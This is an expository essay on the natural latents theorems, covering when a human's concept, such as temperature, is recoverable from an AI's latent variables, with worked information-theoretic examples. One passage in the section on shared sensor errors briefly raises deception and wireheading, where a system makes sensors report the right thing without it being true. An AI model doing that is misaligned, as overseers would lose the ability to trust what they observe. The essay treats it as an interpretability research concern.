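# Natural latents when a human and an AI observe different data or hold different probabilities

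## What does the uniqueness argument prove, and where does it assume shared observables?

A latent variable, such as the bias of a die or the temperature of a gas, is a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. A natural latent is a latent variable that explains everything two parts of the data have in common and whose value can be worked out from either part alone. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, developed the idea from 2023 onwards in posts on the forum LessWrong. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states their main result, a uniqueness theorem for two agents who model the same data. If one agent's latent is natural, then it is a function of the other agent's latents, however different the internal structure of the other model is.

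A human reads a thermometer on a sealed container of gas and reasons about temperature. An AI tracks the positions and velocities of the molecules and predicts their behaviour well, but nobody has given it a variable labelled "temperature". Must its model still contain temperature, in the sense that someone with full access to its internal variables could compute the temperature from them? If so, a person can hope to translate goals or questions about temperature into the AI's terms. If not, the human and the AI could agree on every prediction they both make and still lack a common vocabulary.

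The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence that concepts nevertheless converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard to explain unless they had picked out the likely referents before hearing them, and neural networks seem to contain much structure that humans can interpret. This evidence suggests that concepts tend to converge but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem provides a guarantee by assuming that both agents model the same observables, which the human with the thermometer and the AI with the molecules do not obviously do.

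### Models, predictions and bits

An observable is a variable whose value an agent can in principle see. The theorem needs at least two observables, X1 and X2, usually pictured as parts of the data separated in space or time, such as two chunks of the gas, or this morning's measurements and tonight's. An agent's model is a joint probability distribution over the observables and the agent's latents, which are bundled into a single variable, Λ (lambda). Averaging over the latents gives the agent's predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns to the observables alone.

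Two models can share a predictive distribution but have very different latents, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Alice thinks that a coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and she will see two flips. She gives probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each of the mixed outcomes. Bob's model has no bias. He thinks that the first flip is fair and that the second repeats the first with probability 2/3. He therefore gives the four outcomes the same probabilities as Alice, so no experiment on the two flips can tell their models apart. But Alice's latent is the coin's bias, a number between 0 and 1, while Bob uses the first flip as his latent.

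Wentworth and Lorell measure uncertainty and error in bits. The entropy of a variable, H(Y), is the average of −log₂ P[Y]. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and zero for an outcome that is certain. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty left about Y after learning X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. In Alice and Bob's example, the second flip has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the first flip lowers that only to about 0.92.

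The other tool is KL divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q over the same variables:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P[x] · log₂(P[x] / Q[x])

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average evidence, in bits, that data from P give against Q, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Suppose that Alice's probabilities are right and a third person treats the two flips as independent and fair, giving each outcome probability 1/4. Each pair of flips then gives about 0.08 bits of evidence, on average, against the third person. That figure is also the mutual information between the flips, I(X1; X2), because mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the version of it that treats the variables as independent. Mutual information measures how much knowing one flip reduces the uncertainty about the other, here from 1 bit to about 0.92.

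### Mediators and redunds

A latent Λ *mediates* between X1 and X2 if they are independent given its value:

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

The standard example of a mediator is the unknown bias of a die. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they give information about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. The error in an approximate mediator is the KL divergence between the agent's actual distribution and the factorised one. This equals the conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | Λ), which is the information X1 and X2 still give about each other once Λ is known.

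A mediator may contain any amount of unnecessary information. The earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) gives examples for two chunks of gas. Pressure and temperature together mediate between the chunks, and they still do when combined with the result of an unrelated die roll. The complete microscopic state of one chunk is also a mediator.

*Redundancy* pulls the other way. A latent Λ′ is a redund if each observable alone fixes its value, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

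Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redund is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph cut into small patches, where any patch of the frame is enough to tell the colour. The errors for a redund Λ′ over two chunks are the conditional entropies H(Λ′ | X1) and H(Λ′ | X2). A redund can carry arbitrarily little information. Whether the gas is above 50 °C is a redund over the two chunks, and a constant is a redund over anything.

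A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, which rules out excess and poverty at once. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature qualifies to a good approximation. Any sizeable chunk yields nearly the same precise estimate of it, and, owing to the chaotic motion of the molecules, the microscopic states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. One has to read "temperature" here as temperature rounded to a precision that a single chunk supports, since no finite measurement fixes every decimal place. (A looser, "stochastic" definition, which asks only that each part give the same information about the latent as all the data do, avoids the rounding but weakens the conclusion.)

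Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists if and only if the two parts obey a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and are independent given the constraint's value. If every combination of values for X1 and X2 has some chance of occurring, however small, then f1 and f2 must be constant. In that case, an exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 are independent, and it is trivial. Nearly all the interesting cases are therefore approximate, so the theorem would be of little use if it could not tolerate error.

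### Why a mediator determines a redund

Any mediator Λ between X1 and X2 determines any redund Λ′ over the same X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell call this the Mediator Determines Redund theorem.

*Natural Latents: The Math* compares the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2, through which anything they share must have passed. They share the value of the redund, because each alone determines it. So that value must have passed through the pipe, and someone who can inspect the pipe can read it off.

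The published proof is graphical. It starts from the diagram in which Λ points to X1 and X2, and attaches a copy of Λ′ to each branch. This step relies on the "Dangly Bit Lemma", which Wentworth and Lorell had used a year earlier in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. If X nearly determines Y, the lemma allows a copy of Y to be attached to X in any diagram that holds approximately, and the error grows by at most H(Y | X). Λ then mediates between the two copies of Λ′, which is possible only if Λ determines Λ′.

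Another post, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, restates the theorem in the language of information theory, and in that language an elementary derivation takes only a few lines. Write m for the mediation error I(X1; X2 | Λ), and r1 and r2 for the redundancy errors H(Λ′ | X1) and H(Λ′ | X2). The target is H(Λ′ | Λ), the uncertainty about the redund that remains for someone who knows the mediator. Split it into the part that X1 would clear up and the part that would survive even then:

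H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1)

The last term is at most r1, because X1 leaves only r1 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ and extra knowledge never raises the average. As for the term before it, X1 has at least as much information about the pair (Λ′, X2) as about Λ′ alone, and so, by the chain rule for mutual information,

I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | X2, Λ)

On the right, the first quantity is m. The second is at most r2, because X2 leaves no more than r2 bits about Λ′ for X1 to supply. Altogether,

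H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + r1 + r2

If both redundancy errors are at most r, this becomes m + 2r, the bound in the paper. The theorem also holds for more than two observables, but the proven bound gets worse as their number grows. Wentworth and Lorell therefore advise grouping the data into a few large parts. For example, it is better to treat a thousand die rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each than as a thousand separate observables.

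A natural latent Λ is both a mediator and a redund. Because it is a redund, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is a mediator, it determines every other redund, so it is the largest redund. If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each therefore determines the other. A natural latent is thus unique up to isomorphism, meaning that any two carry the same information under different labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, each leaves only a bounded number of bits of uncertainty about the other.

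### From the theorem to two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of X1 and X2, with latents ΛA and ΛB. Each latent mediates between X1 and X2 under its owner's model. The two models also give the same predictive distribution, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call Agreement on Observables. In their Guaranteed Translatability theorem, they prove that Alice can be certain ΛA is a function of ΛB, without knowing anything else about Bob, if and only if ΛA is natural.

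The "if" half is the minimality corollary applied to Bob's latent, which is a mediator and so determines Alice's natural latent. In the gas example, this applies even to some models very unlike a human's. An AI's latent could be the full trajectory of every molecule between the two chunks. Those trajectories make the chunks independent, so temperature, as estimated from the chunks, is approximately a function of them, even though no single number in the AI's model corresponds to a thermometer reading.

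The "only if" half holds because Bob can always use X1 as his latent. X1 is trivially a mediator between X1 and X2, since X2 gives no further information about X1 once X1 is known. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must be a function of X1 and, by the same reasoning, of X2. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent is a mediator by assumption, so it is natural. Without that assumption, a constant would satisfy the guarantee, because it is a function of anything, but it would be useless.

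The two-flip example shows what happens to a latent that fails the test. Bob uses the first flip as his latent. Alice's latent, the coin's bias, is a good mediator, but one flip does not determine it, so she cannot recover it from Bob's model. More flips per batch would help her, as the next example shows, but with only two flips she has no guarantee of recovering it.

The theorem guarantees that a function from ΛB to ΛA exists, but not that it is easy to find or compute. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. A reviewer of the 2023 post, in LessWrong's review of that year's posts, makes the related complaint that a system with a lot of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The theorem would still hold and the information would still be there,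 but anyone interpreting the system's internals might not find it in an easily accessible form.

### A thousand flips, twice

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and, like Alice, considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000, X1 and then X2, and takes the median of each batch, which for heads and tails amounts to the majority result. The bias is the mediator Λ, and the median of the first batch is the candidate redund Λ′.

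The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so the redundancy error for that batch is also zero. All the error comes from predicting the first batch's median from the second batch. This error is the entropy of whether the first batch has a majority of heads, given the number of heads in the second batch, averaged over every possible number. Under the uniform prior, each count from 0 to 1,000 has probability 1/1,001, and the average is 0.058 bits.

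A rough calculation supports the number. The medians are uncertain only when the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about ±0.03, so the uncertain range is about 0.06 wide and has prior probability 0.06. Within that range the median carries roughly 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits overall.

Putting 0.058 into the general formula gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median on average, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. This bound is looser than necessary because the general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice. The paper leaves the improvement as an exercise, but the version of the bound with separate errors gives 0 + 0 + 0.058, or 0.058 bits. The actual remaining uncertainty is about 0.041 bits by the normal approximation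 to the binomial (a quick calculation, not in the paper).

If Carol had taken one flip per batch instead of a thousand, the same calculation would have given a redundancy error of 0.92 bits, the same as for Alice and Bob's two flips, and the bound would have been too weak to be useful. The guarantee is strong when each part of the data is enough on its own to determine the concept.

### What "shared observables" takes for granted

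Agreement on Observables combines several assumptions, and a human and an AI could satisfy some but not others.

Alice's and Bob's models must both include the variables X1 and X2. The agents don't have to see all the same things, and Wentworth and Lorell say explicitly that there may be further observables about which they disagree. An AI with an infrared camera and a human without one can still meet the condition, as long as both model the same two parts of the world. They don't need to have observed those parts on the same occasions. In the 2023 post's coin example, two people make 1,000 flips each. The theorem can apply even if neither sees the other's flips, as long as each person's model includes both batches.

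The two agents must also divide the data into parts in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell flag this as a crucial assumption, and a toy example (not from the paper) shows why. Let the data be four bits a, b, c and d, where a and b are independent fair coin flips, c is a copy of a, and d is a copy of b. If X1 is the pair (a, b) and X2 is the pair (c, d), each part determines the other, and the natural latent is the pair of values, which carries 2 bits. If X1 is (a, c) and X2 is (b, d), the parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant, which carries 0 bits. An agent who divides the data in this second way needs no latent to explain how the parts relate, so its model contains nothing from which to recover the 2 bits. The guarantee therefore fails even if both agents have the same four bits and the same probabilities. The reviewer of the 2023 post remarks that Wentworth's posts are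 not clear on how to pick out the X variables from a general stream of data. The problem is harder for two agents, since both have to pick the same variables.

The argument also assumes shared probabilities, because Agreement on Observables requires Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probability to every possible value of the data. The derivation above relies on this when it adds the redundancy errors r1 and r2, which belong to Alice's latent, to the mediation error m, which belongs to Bob's. These errors can be added only because a single distribution over X1 and X2 underlies both latents. That distribution doesn't have to be correct, so two agents who share a mistaken view of the world can still translate between their models. But the bound has no term for imperfect agreement, as it does for imperfect mediation and redundancy, and Wentworth's post *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*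 already warns that arguably small differences in the predictive distributions can sometimes cause large failures.

The remaining assumption is that the two latents are related only through the data. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* ensures this by having two agents receive the same spreadsheet and build their models independently. Stochastic natural latents can otherwise have a private connection. Suppose Bob's latent includes a private random bit, and Alice's latent is the exclusive-or of that bit and a bit of X1, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Alice's latent alone looks like noise unrelated to the data, but combining it with Bob's private bit recovers the bit of X1. The two latents together therefore reveal something about X1 that Bob's latent alone need not contain, and the pipe picture fails. The 2023 post removes such connections by redrawing the natural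 latent at random, given the data. A footnote to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* suggests instead requiring that the data nearly determine one of the two latents. The 2025 paper includes that requirement in its definition of redundancy, so its error bound holds for any joint distribution that includes both latents and respects both models. Every inequality in the derivation holds whatever private connection the latents have. A human and an AI can do without this assumption more easily than the others in this group.

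The others are harder to set aside, and readers of the posts noticed this early. The reviewer lists as limitations that both learners need access to the same or very similar low-level observables and must have learned the same beliefs. The reviewer adds that an additional constraint on the latent partly fixes the problem with beliefs. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objects that two Bayesian agents hardly ever receive the same data, and proposes a more realistic case with three spreadsheets, one for each agent alone and one for both. The first agent may then have learned things for which the second has no latent, and it is not clear how the first could communicate them. The post's author accepted the objection and called the model oversimplified on this point. The gas example has the same problem to a greater degree, since the human's model is about a thermometer reading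 and the AI's is about molecules, and no variable in the story as it stands appears in both.

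## If the AI sees finer data, does its model still contain the human's concept?

The gas example lacks a variable that both agents model, but one is easy to add. Suppose each of two chunks of the gas contains a thermometer, and the AI tracks every molecule in each chunk, including those that make up the thermometer. The AI can then work out what each thermometer reads. Its data is finer than the human's because it can compute the human's observables from its own, and the human can't do the reverse.

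In the comments on *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a less technical post about the theorem, a reader pointed out that AIs can learn from variables that humans can't learn much from. The reader said the theory therefore needs to cover a mind that has learned from a superset of another mind's variables. The reply was that it already does, because the agents need to agree only about X1 and X2. A follow-up comment asked whether this holds only for latents that make X1 and X2 independent of each other. It does, and this is a restriction because the AI's latents explain how the molecules in one chunk relate to the molecules in the other, and it isn't obvious that they also explain how the two thermometer readings relate.

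They do, if each reading depends only on its own chunk. Wentworth and Lorell don't work out this case, but the derivation below and the examples after it (the microscopic tag, the lamp and the faulty sensors) are elementary consequences of their theorem.

### Why the concept survives

Let Y1 and Y2 be the AI's observables, the molecular states of the two chunks. Let X1 and X2 be the human's observables, the two readings, with X1 = g1(Y1) and X2 = g2(Y2). Both agents assign the same probabilities to the readings. The AI has a latent ΛAI that mediates between Y1 and Y2 with error m = I(Y1; Y2 | ΛAI). The human has a redund ΛH over the readings, with errors r1 = H(ΛH | X1) and r2 = H(ΛH | X2).

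Processing data can't add information to them, so the readings can't share more information than the molecules do:

I(X1; X2 | ΛAI) ≤ I(Y1; Y2 | ΛAI) = m

To see why, we can replace Y1 with the pair (X1, Y1) and Y2 with the pair (X2, Y2). This leaves the right-hand side unchanged because each Y determines its own X. The chain rule then splits the right-hand side into I(X1; X2 | ΛAI) plus other terms, none of which can be negative.

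So the AI's latent mediates between the readings at least as well as it mediates between the molecules. The Mediator Determines Redund theorem now applies to X1 and X2:

H(ΛH | ΛAI) ≤ I(X1; X2 | ΛAI) + r1 + r2 ≤ m + r1 + r2

This is the same bound as for two agents with identical data. The AI's latent doesn't have to be natural, and the human doesn't need any beliefs about molecules. The AI's beliefs about molecules can be wrong, as long as they imply the same probabilities for the readings as the human's model does.

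The formula puts the two agents' latents into one joint distribution, which raises the question of whose distribution it is. This question came up in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, where someone answered that one agent could be reasoning about both latents at once, but admitted that this was still "a bit fishy conceptually". When the AI sees finer data, the joint distribution is clearly the AI's, because the AI can compute the readings from the molecules and then apply the human's rule for getting from readings to ΛH.

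An AI may also observe things outside both parts, such as the rest of the gas. Wentworth and Lorell covered this case in 2023 by adding a variable Z for everything else in the world, which can depend on X1 and X2 in any way. The conclusion still follows if the mediator makes X1 and X2 independent and Z gives no information about the redund beyond what either X1 or X2 alone gives. The second condition always holds when X1 and X2 each determine the redund exactly.

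The bound is measured in bits, not as a proportion, so the finer the AI's data, the more easily a proportionally tiny error can include an entire human concept. Suppose the two chunks share a million bits of microscopic information and the AI's latent accounts for 99.9% of them. That is an excellent model by most standards, but m is 1,000 bits. A temperature with eight equally likely levels carries only 3 bits, and all 3 could be among the 1,000 that the latent leaves out.

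The middle expression in the formula is more informative than m in such cases. It depends on I(X1; X2 | ΛAI), the information that the readings still give about each other once we know the AI's latent. An AI that discarded nearly all the microscopic detail but kept the temperature would have an enormous error over the molecules and no error over the readings.

### Why translation runs only one way

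Suppose either chunk alone determines both the temperature and a microscopic tag, which is some pattern in the molecules. The temperature has eight equally likely levels (3 bits). The tag has 1,048,576 equally likely values (20 bits) and is independent of the temperature. Everything else about each chunk is independent of the other chunk. The thermometers show the temperature and nothing about the tag.

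The human's natural latent is the temperature, which explains everything the two readings have in common. The AI's two parts also share the tag, so the AI's natural latent is the temperature and the tag together, 23 bits in all. Those 23 bits determine the temperature, but someone who knows only the temperature still has 20 bits of uncertainty about the AI's latent, because the AI distinguishes more than a million cases for each level on the human's scale.

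The uniqueness of natural latents still holds, because it applies to one fixed set of observables. Finer observables make redundancy easier to satisfy and mediation harder. For example, the temperature still satisfies redundancy over the molecules but no longer satisfies mediation.

A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* argued that a real gas would have such a tag. In the commenter's example, a closed room was once colder on one side than on the other and has since evened out. Because the laws of physics are deterministic and the room started in a state of lower entropy, the gas can only have reached a small fraction of the microscopic states that fit its present temperature and pressure. A "hypercomputer" could therefore find more information shared between two chunks of the gas than temperature and pressure, so the commenter would not call the chunks even approximately independent.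 They look independent to people because people can't keep track of the rest. The commenter didn't calculate how large the tag would be, and using it would mean undoing a great deal of chaotic motion, so the argument has little bearing on any AI with realistic sensors. But it does show that whether the chunks are independent given the temperature depends partly on the observer.

Detecting more ordinary tags doesn't require a hypercomputer. If the gas came from a cylinder with a trace impurity, a good enough spectrometer could measure the impurity in any chunk. An AI with the spectrometer would need a latent for the impurity, but a human with a thermometer would not.

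The distance between the parts also affects the size of the tag. Wentworth and Lorell discuss Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. In some of these chains, after enough steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest has mixed so thoroughly that its starting value no longer matters. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one. So if an AI compares the gas at two moments very close together, the parts will share a lot of microscopic detail, and much less if the moments are an hour apart, though the impurity remains in both cases.

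For some purposes, people only need a function from the AI's latents to their own, and under the conditions above one exists. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the "pointers problem", which is that people's values concern variables in their own models of the world, such as friends and trees, and not the states of quantum fields. An AI that is to act on those values has to find the same variables in its own terms. For example, a person who wants the AI to keep a room at a certain temperature needs a function from the AI's latents to temperature. Such a function doesn't help a person who wants to know what else the AI is tracking. The tag may strongly affect what the AI does next, but the human has no latent that corresponds to it.

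### Readings that mix the AI's parts

The derivation relied on each human observable being computable from one of the AI's parts. Without that condition the result can fail completely.

Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches, one at the top and one at the bottom, and is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. The AI records the switch positions, Y1 and Y2, which are independent fair bits. The human sees only the lamp, from the top landing (X1) and from the bottom landing (X2), so X1 and X2 both equal the exclusive-or of Y1 and Y2. The AI can compute both of the human's observables from its data, and the two agents agree that the lamp is on half the time and looks the same from either landing.

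The human has a perfect natural latent, whether the lamp is on, which carries 1 bit. The AI needs no latent, because the two parts of its data are already independent. A constant mediates between them with zero error but carries no information about the lamp, so translation loses the whole bit.

The AI can still work out the state of the lamp whenever it has seen both switches. But the theorem is about what someone can learn from the AI's latents, and no latent here has anything to do with the lamp. The same could happen with any concept based on comparing two separate things, such as whether two accounts balance or two clocks agree, if the AI treats those things as separate parts and finds them unrelated.

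### Errors that both sensors share

Now suppose the AI tracks the gas but not the thermometers' electronics. Both thermometers take their calibration from the same file, which the AI can't see, and there is an even chance that the file adds one degree to every reading. If we ignore the microscopic tag, the AI's natural latent is just the temperature.

The human's two readings always match, and their common value is the human's natural latent. The human calls it "temperature", but it is the temperature plus the error in the file. Someone who knows the AI's latent knows the true temperature but still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the human's latent. In a worse case, both thermometers are disconnected from the gas and respond to the same stray voltage. The human then still has a natural latent, but it is unrelated to the gas.

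The follow-up comment on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* also noted a resemblance to the "classic issues" of deception and wireheading, in which a system makes the sensors report the right thing without making it true. Shared sensor error is a concrete version of that worry, because the naturality conditions can't distinguish a fact about the world that both sensors detect from a fault that both sensors have.

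Independent noise does much less harm than a shared error. Suppose each thermometer shows only "hot" or "cold", with equal probability, and is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. For someone who knows the true state, one thermometer's mistake gives no clue to the other's reading, so the mediation error stays at zero. The noise raises the redundancy errors, because a single reading leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the true state. The bound becomes about 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. Better thermometers or averages over several readings would lower it further, but more readings through the same faulty file would not remove the shared error.

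In both the lamp and calibration examples, the loss equals I(X1; X2 | ΛAI), which is 1 bit. This suggests a check that doesn't require knowing in advance what has gone wrong. We can record the human's two readings and the AI's latent on many occasions, and test whether one reading still helps predict the other once the latent is known. If it does, the latent is missing something the readings have in common.

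One remedy is to add each reading to the corresponding part of the AI's data. Each reading is then a function of its own part, so the derivation applies again. In the lamp example, the enlarged parts are the top switch with the lamp and the bottom switch with the lamp. Either part now determines the other, so the AI's natural latent consists of both switch positions, which determine the lamp's state. In the calibration example, the AI's latent has to include the error in the file as well as the temperature. The AI can then tell the two apart, which the human can't do.

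This remedy requires the AI to model the human's sensors and to have latents that explain them. An AI that learned only to predict the gas would have no reason to do either.

### How should the data be divided?

With finer data the two agents can't divide the data into literally the same parts, as the theorem assumes, so that assumption needs restating. The simplest version is that each human part lies inside one AI part, as each thermometer lies inside one chunk of gas. But this is stricter than necessary. Let s1 = H(ΛH | Y1) and s2 = H(ΛH | Y2) be the uncertainty about the human's latent for someone who sees only one of the AI's parts. The theorem then applies directly to the AI's own data:

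H(ΛH | ΛAI) ≤ m + s1 + s2

So it is enough that someone could work out the human's concept from each of the AI's parts alone. A chunk of gas is enough to work out the temperature, but the position of one switch is not enough to tell whether the lamp is on.

The thousand rolls of a die with unknown bias pass the test when split into two batches of 500, because each batch gives an estimate of each face's probability that is accurate to within about 0.017 (for a die that is close to fair). They fail when each roll is treated as a separate part, because no single roll comes close to determining the bias. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate, but that satisfies only a weaker form of redundancy.

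The die also shows that the AI's parts don't have to match the human's. Suppose the AI divides the rolls into the first 500 and the last 500, while the human hears about the odd-numbered rolls from one friend and the even-numbered rolls from another. Each of the human's batches then includes rolls from both of the AI's parts. Each of the AI's parts still passes the test, because any 500 rolls are enough to estimate the bias.

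Dividing the data differently would also keep the human's lamp concept in the AI's model. One part could be both switches at noon, and the other both switches a minute later, with nobody on the stairs in between. Each part then determines the state of the lamp. The AI needs a 2-bit latent for the switch positions, and that latent determines whether the lamp is on. With the same sensors as before, whether the AI's model contains the human's concept depends on whether someone groups the data by place or by time.

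Someone therefore has to choose the division. The reviewer complained that the posts don't explain how to get the parts from a general stream of data, and that problem is more serious here. In the published examples, the parts are chunks, batches or moments picked by a person who already knew the answer. Trying every division isn't feasible, because a thousand variables can be split into two groups in about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ ways.

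The comments on *Natural Latents: The Math* contain two ideas for narrowing the choice. One is locality. Sensors occupy particular places at particular times, so the causal structure of the world may already be a reason to make each part a small region of space and time. The commenter who proposed this expected it to settle most of the question, but granted that it doesn't determine how large the regions should be. This seems reasonable for a human and an AI in the same room, and it works well for temperature. But it would give the wrong answer for the lamp if the regions were the top and bottom of the stairs.

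The other idea is to split each variable into its properties. One reader imagined three boxes of doughnuts that all have the same ratio of big to small, although only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, and asked whether the extra link between those two boxes rules out a natural latent for all three. Another reader suggested separating each doughnut's size from its flavour and looking for a latent over size alone. An observer with coarser data, who can see only the doughnuts' sizes, does this automatically and could find a natural latent across all three boxes, given enough doughnuts from each. An observer who also tastes the doughnuts has to explain the shared flavour ratio as well.

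The reader who suggested the split soon had doubts about it. In practice everything is correlated with everything else, so a search for convenient properties would nearly always find something. It should find the concept of a tree in a thousand trees, but it would probably also find a "concept" in a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, where there should be none. For now the theory takes the split as an input, and a human and an AI with very different sensors would have to settle it by some other means.

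### Determining the temperature without storing it

Suppose the parts are well chosen and all the errors are zero, so the AI's latent determines the human's concept exactly. The AI may still have nothing inside it that looks like that concept.

In the plainest case, a full microscopic simulation of the gas stores a position and a velocity for each molecule. It doesn't store a temperature, and it runs without computing one. For a gas of single atoms, the temperature is two thirds of the average kinetic energy per atom, divided by Boltzmann's constant. A physicist with access to the simulation could compute this in a few lines of code, but only because physicists had already worked out the formula.

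The exact average energy over both chunks can't serve as the shared latent, because a person who knows it and the exact energy of one chunk can calculate the exact energy of the other. The chunks are then not independent given the latent. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with the die, where the exact frequencies over all the rolls, together with every roll but one, reveal the missing roll. A little rounding or added noise removes the problem by wiping out the last few digits. A slightly blurred function of the molecules therefore matches the human's temperature better than the exact average does.

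The gas is an easy case because the formula is short, but the theorem does not guarantee a short formula. Suppose the AI whose latent consists of a 3-bit temperature and a 20-bit tag stores them in a scrambled form. It keeps the tag but replaces the temperature with the exclusive-or of the temperature and a 3-bit code that depends on the tag, where each of the eight possible codes belongs to the same number of tags. The latent still has 23 bits and still determines the temperature, so every entropy in the theorem is unchanged. But the stored tag and the stored 3-bit number are each independent of the temperature, which can be recovered only from both together. If the codes follow no pattern, a person would need a table of about 3.1 million bits to read off a 3-bit temperature, and to build the table they would have to see each of the million tags at least once alongside a thermometer reading.

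A former scientist who commented on *Natural Latents: The Math* had never much feared that an AI would arrive at a physics without pressure and temperature as well-defined abstractions "represented in it", and found the uniqueness proof reassuring. The proof supports the claim that these abstractions are well-defined. But a scrambled latent satisfies the theorem as well as a tidy one does, so the proof doesn't show that the abstractions are represented, if that means stored in a form someone could find.

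Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect real systems to be tidier than this, though they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem. They suggest that a system that has to predict some observables from others, with limited bandwidth somewhere along the way, will tend to represent the natural latent as an intermediate step, because it is the smallest variable that is enough for the prediction. With finer data, the argument also depends on what the system has to predict. The AI needs all 23 bits to predict one chunk's molecules from the other's as well as possible, and nothing about that task separates the 3 bits of temperature from the rest. It needs only those 3 bits to predict one thermometer from the other chunk's molecules, and a channel that could carry no more than that would exclude the tag.

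## What if the human and the AI share only some observables, or none?

An AI with finer data than the human can compute everything the human sees. More often, each side has some data that the other lacks, as in the three-spreadsheet objection to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*. Suppose the AI gets spreadsheets A and AB, while the human gets B and AB. The human can infer whatever AB reveals about A, but may have no latent for the other things the AI learned from A. The AI doesn't know what the human has learned from B, so it can't tell which parts of a message would be new to the human.

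The commenter who raised the objection compared this to explaining the post to a cat, which doesn't know that reading exists. Even a person without the right background would need a long exchange to establish the concepts. The post's author conceded the simplification. The commenter thought it was harmless for explaining why so many different agents have interpretable features, but not for building tools to interpret an AI or finding out what those tools would miss.

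In the post, each row of a spreadsheet is a sample and each column is an observable, so the objection covers both different samples and different observables. If A, B and AB contain different rows under the same column headings, both agents model the same observables but have seen different samples. Their probabilities may differ at first, but they will converge with enough rows from the same source. If the spreadsheets contain different columns, the agents have different observables, and more rows won't change that.

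### What the theorem guarantees with some shared columns

If the human and the AI share only some observables, the theorem still applies to those, because Wentworth and Lorell allow each agent to have others. Let S1 and S2 be two parts of the shared observables. If one agent has a latent that is natural over S1 and S2, that latent is a function of the other agent's latents, as long as the other agent's latents mediate between S1 and S2 and the agents agree on the probabilities of S1 and S2.

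An agent with private columns may not meet the mediation condition. Suppose S1 and S2 are daily ice-cream sales in two neighbouring towns, and the human explains their relationship with a latent for the day's temperature. If the AI's private spreadsheet lists the temperature, the AI doesn't need a latent for it, because the sales in the two towns are already independent given that column. The human's concept is then in the AI's data rather than its latents. The theorem works for any mediator, so we can fix this by treating the AI's private columns and its latents together as the mediator.

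The theorem gives no such guarantee for a latent that the AI learned from A alone. The human's latents are certain to determine it only if someone could work it out from S1 alone and also from S2 alone, which is the same test as for finer data. Suppose the AI learns from A when the first town holds its festivals. Ice-cream sales in that town jump on those days, so the human could in principle infer the festivals from AB. But sales in the second town don't change, so the human doesn't need a latent for festivals to explain how the two towns' sales are related. The human's latents can therefore omit information that the shared data contains.

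### Four instruments and no shared observable

Suppose the human and the AI share no observables. A rigid, sealed vessel of gas has two thermometers, X1 and X2, which only the human can read, and two pressure gauges, X3 and X4, which only the AI can read. The volume and amount of gas are fixed, so the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature, and any one instrument is enough to work out both.

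If a natural latent Λ exists over all four instruments, the human and the AI have the same latent up to relabelling. This is an elementary consequence of the published theorem, but is not itself a published result. The four readings are independent given Λ, and each reading alone determines Λ. The same holds for any two of the readings, so Λ is natural over the human's X1 and X2 and also over the AI's X3 and X4. Natural latents over the same observables are unique up to relabelling, so the human's latent ΛH and the AI's latent ΛAI both carry the same information as Λ, though the human may express it in kelvins and the AI in pascals.

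The argument tolerates some error:

H(ΛH | ΛAI) ≤ H(ΛH | Λ) + H(Λ | ΛAI) ≤ (m + 2rH) + (mAI + 2r)

Here m is the mediation error of Λ over all four instruments, and r is its largest redundancy error. The human's latent has redundancy errors of at most rH over the thermometers, and the AI's latent has a mediation error of mAI over the gauges. If each of these errors is at most 0.05 bits, someone who knows the AI's latent has at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the human's. The bound for two agents who share both observables would be 0.15 bits.

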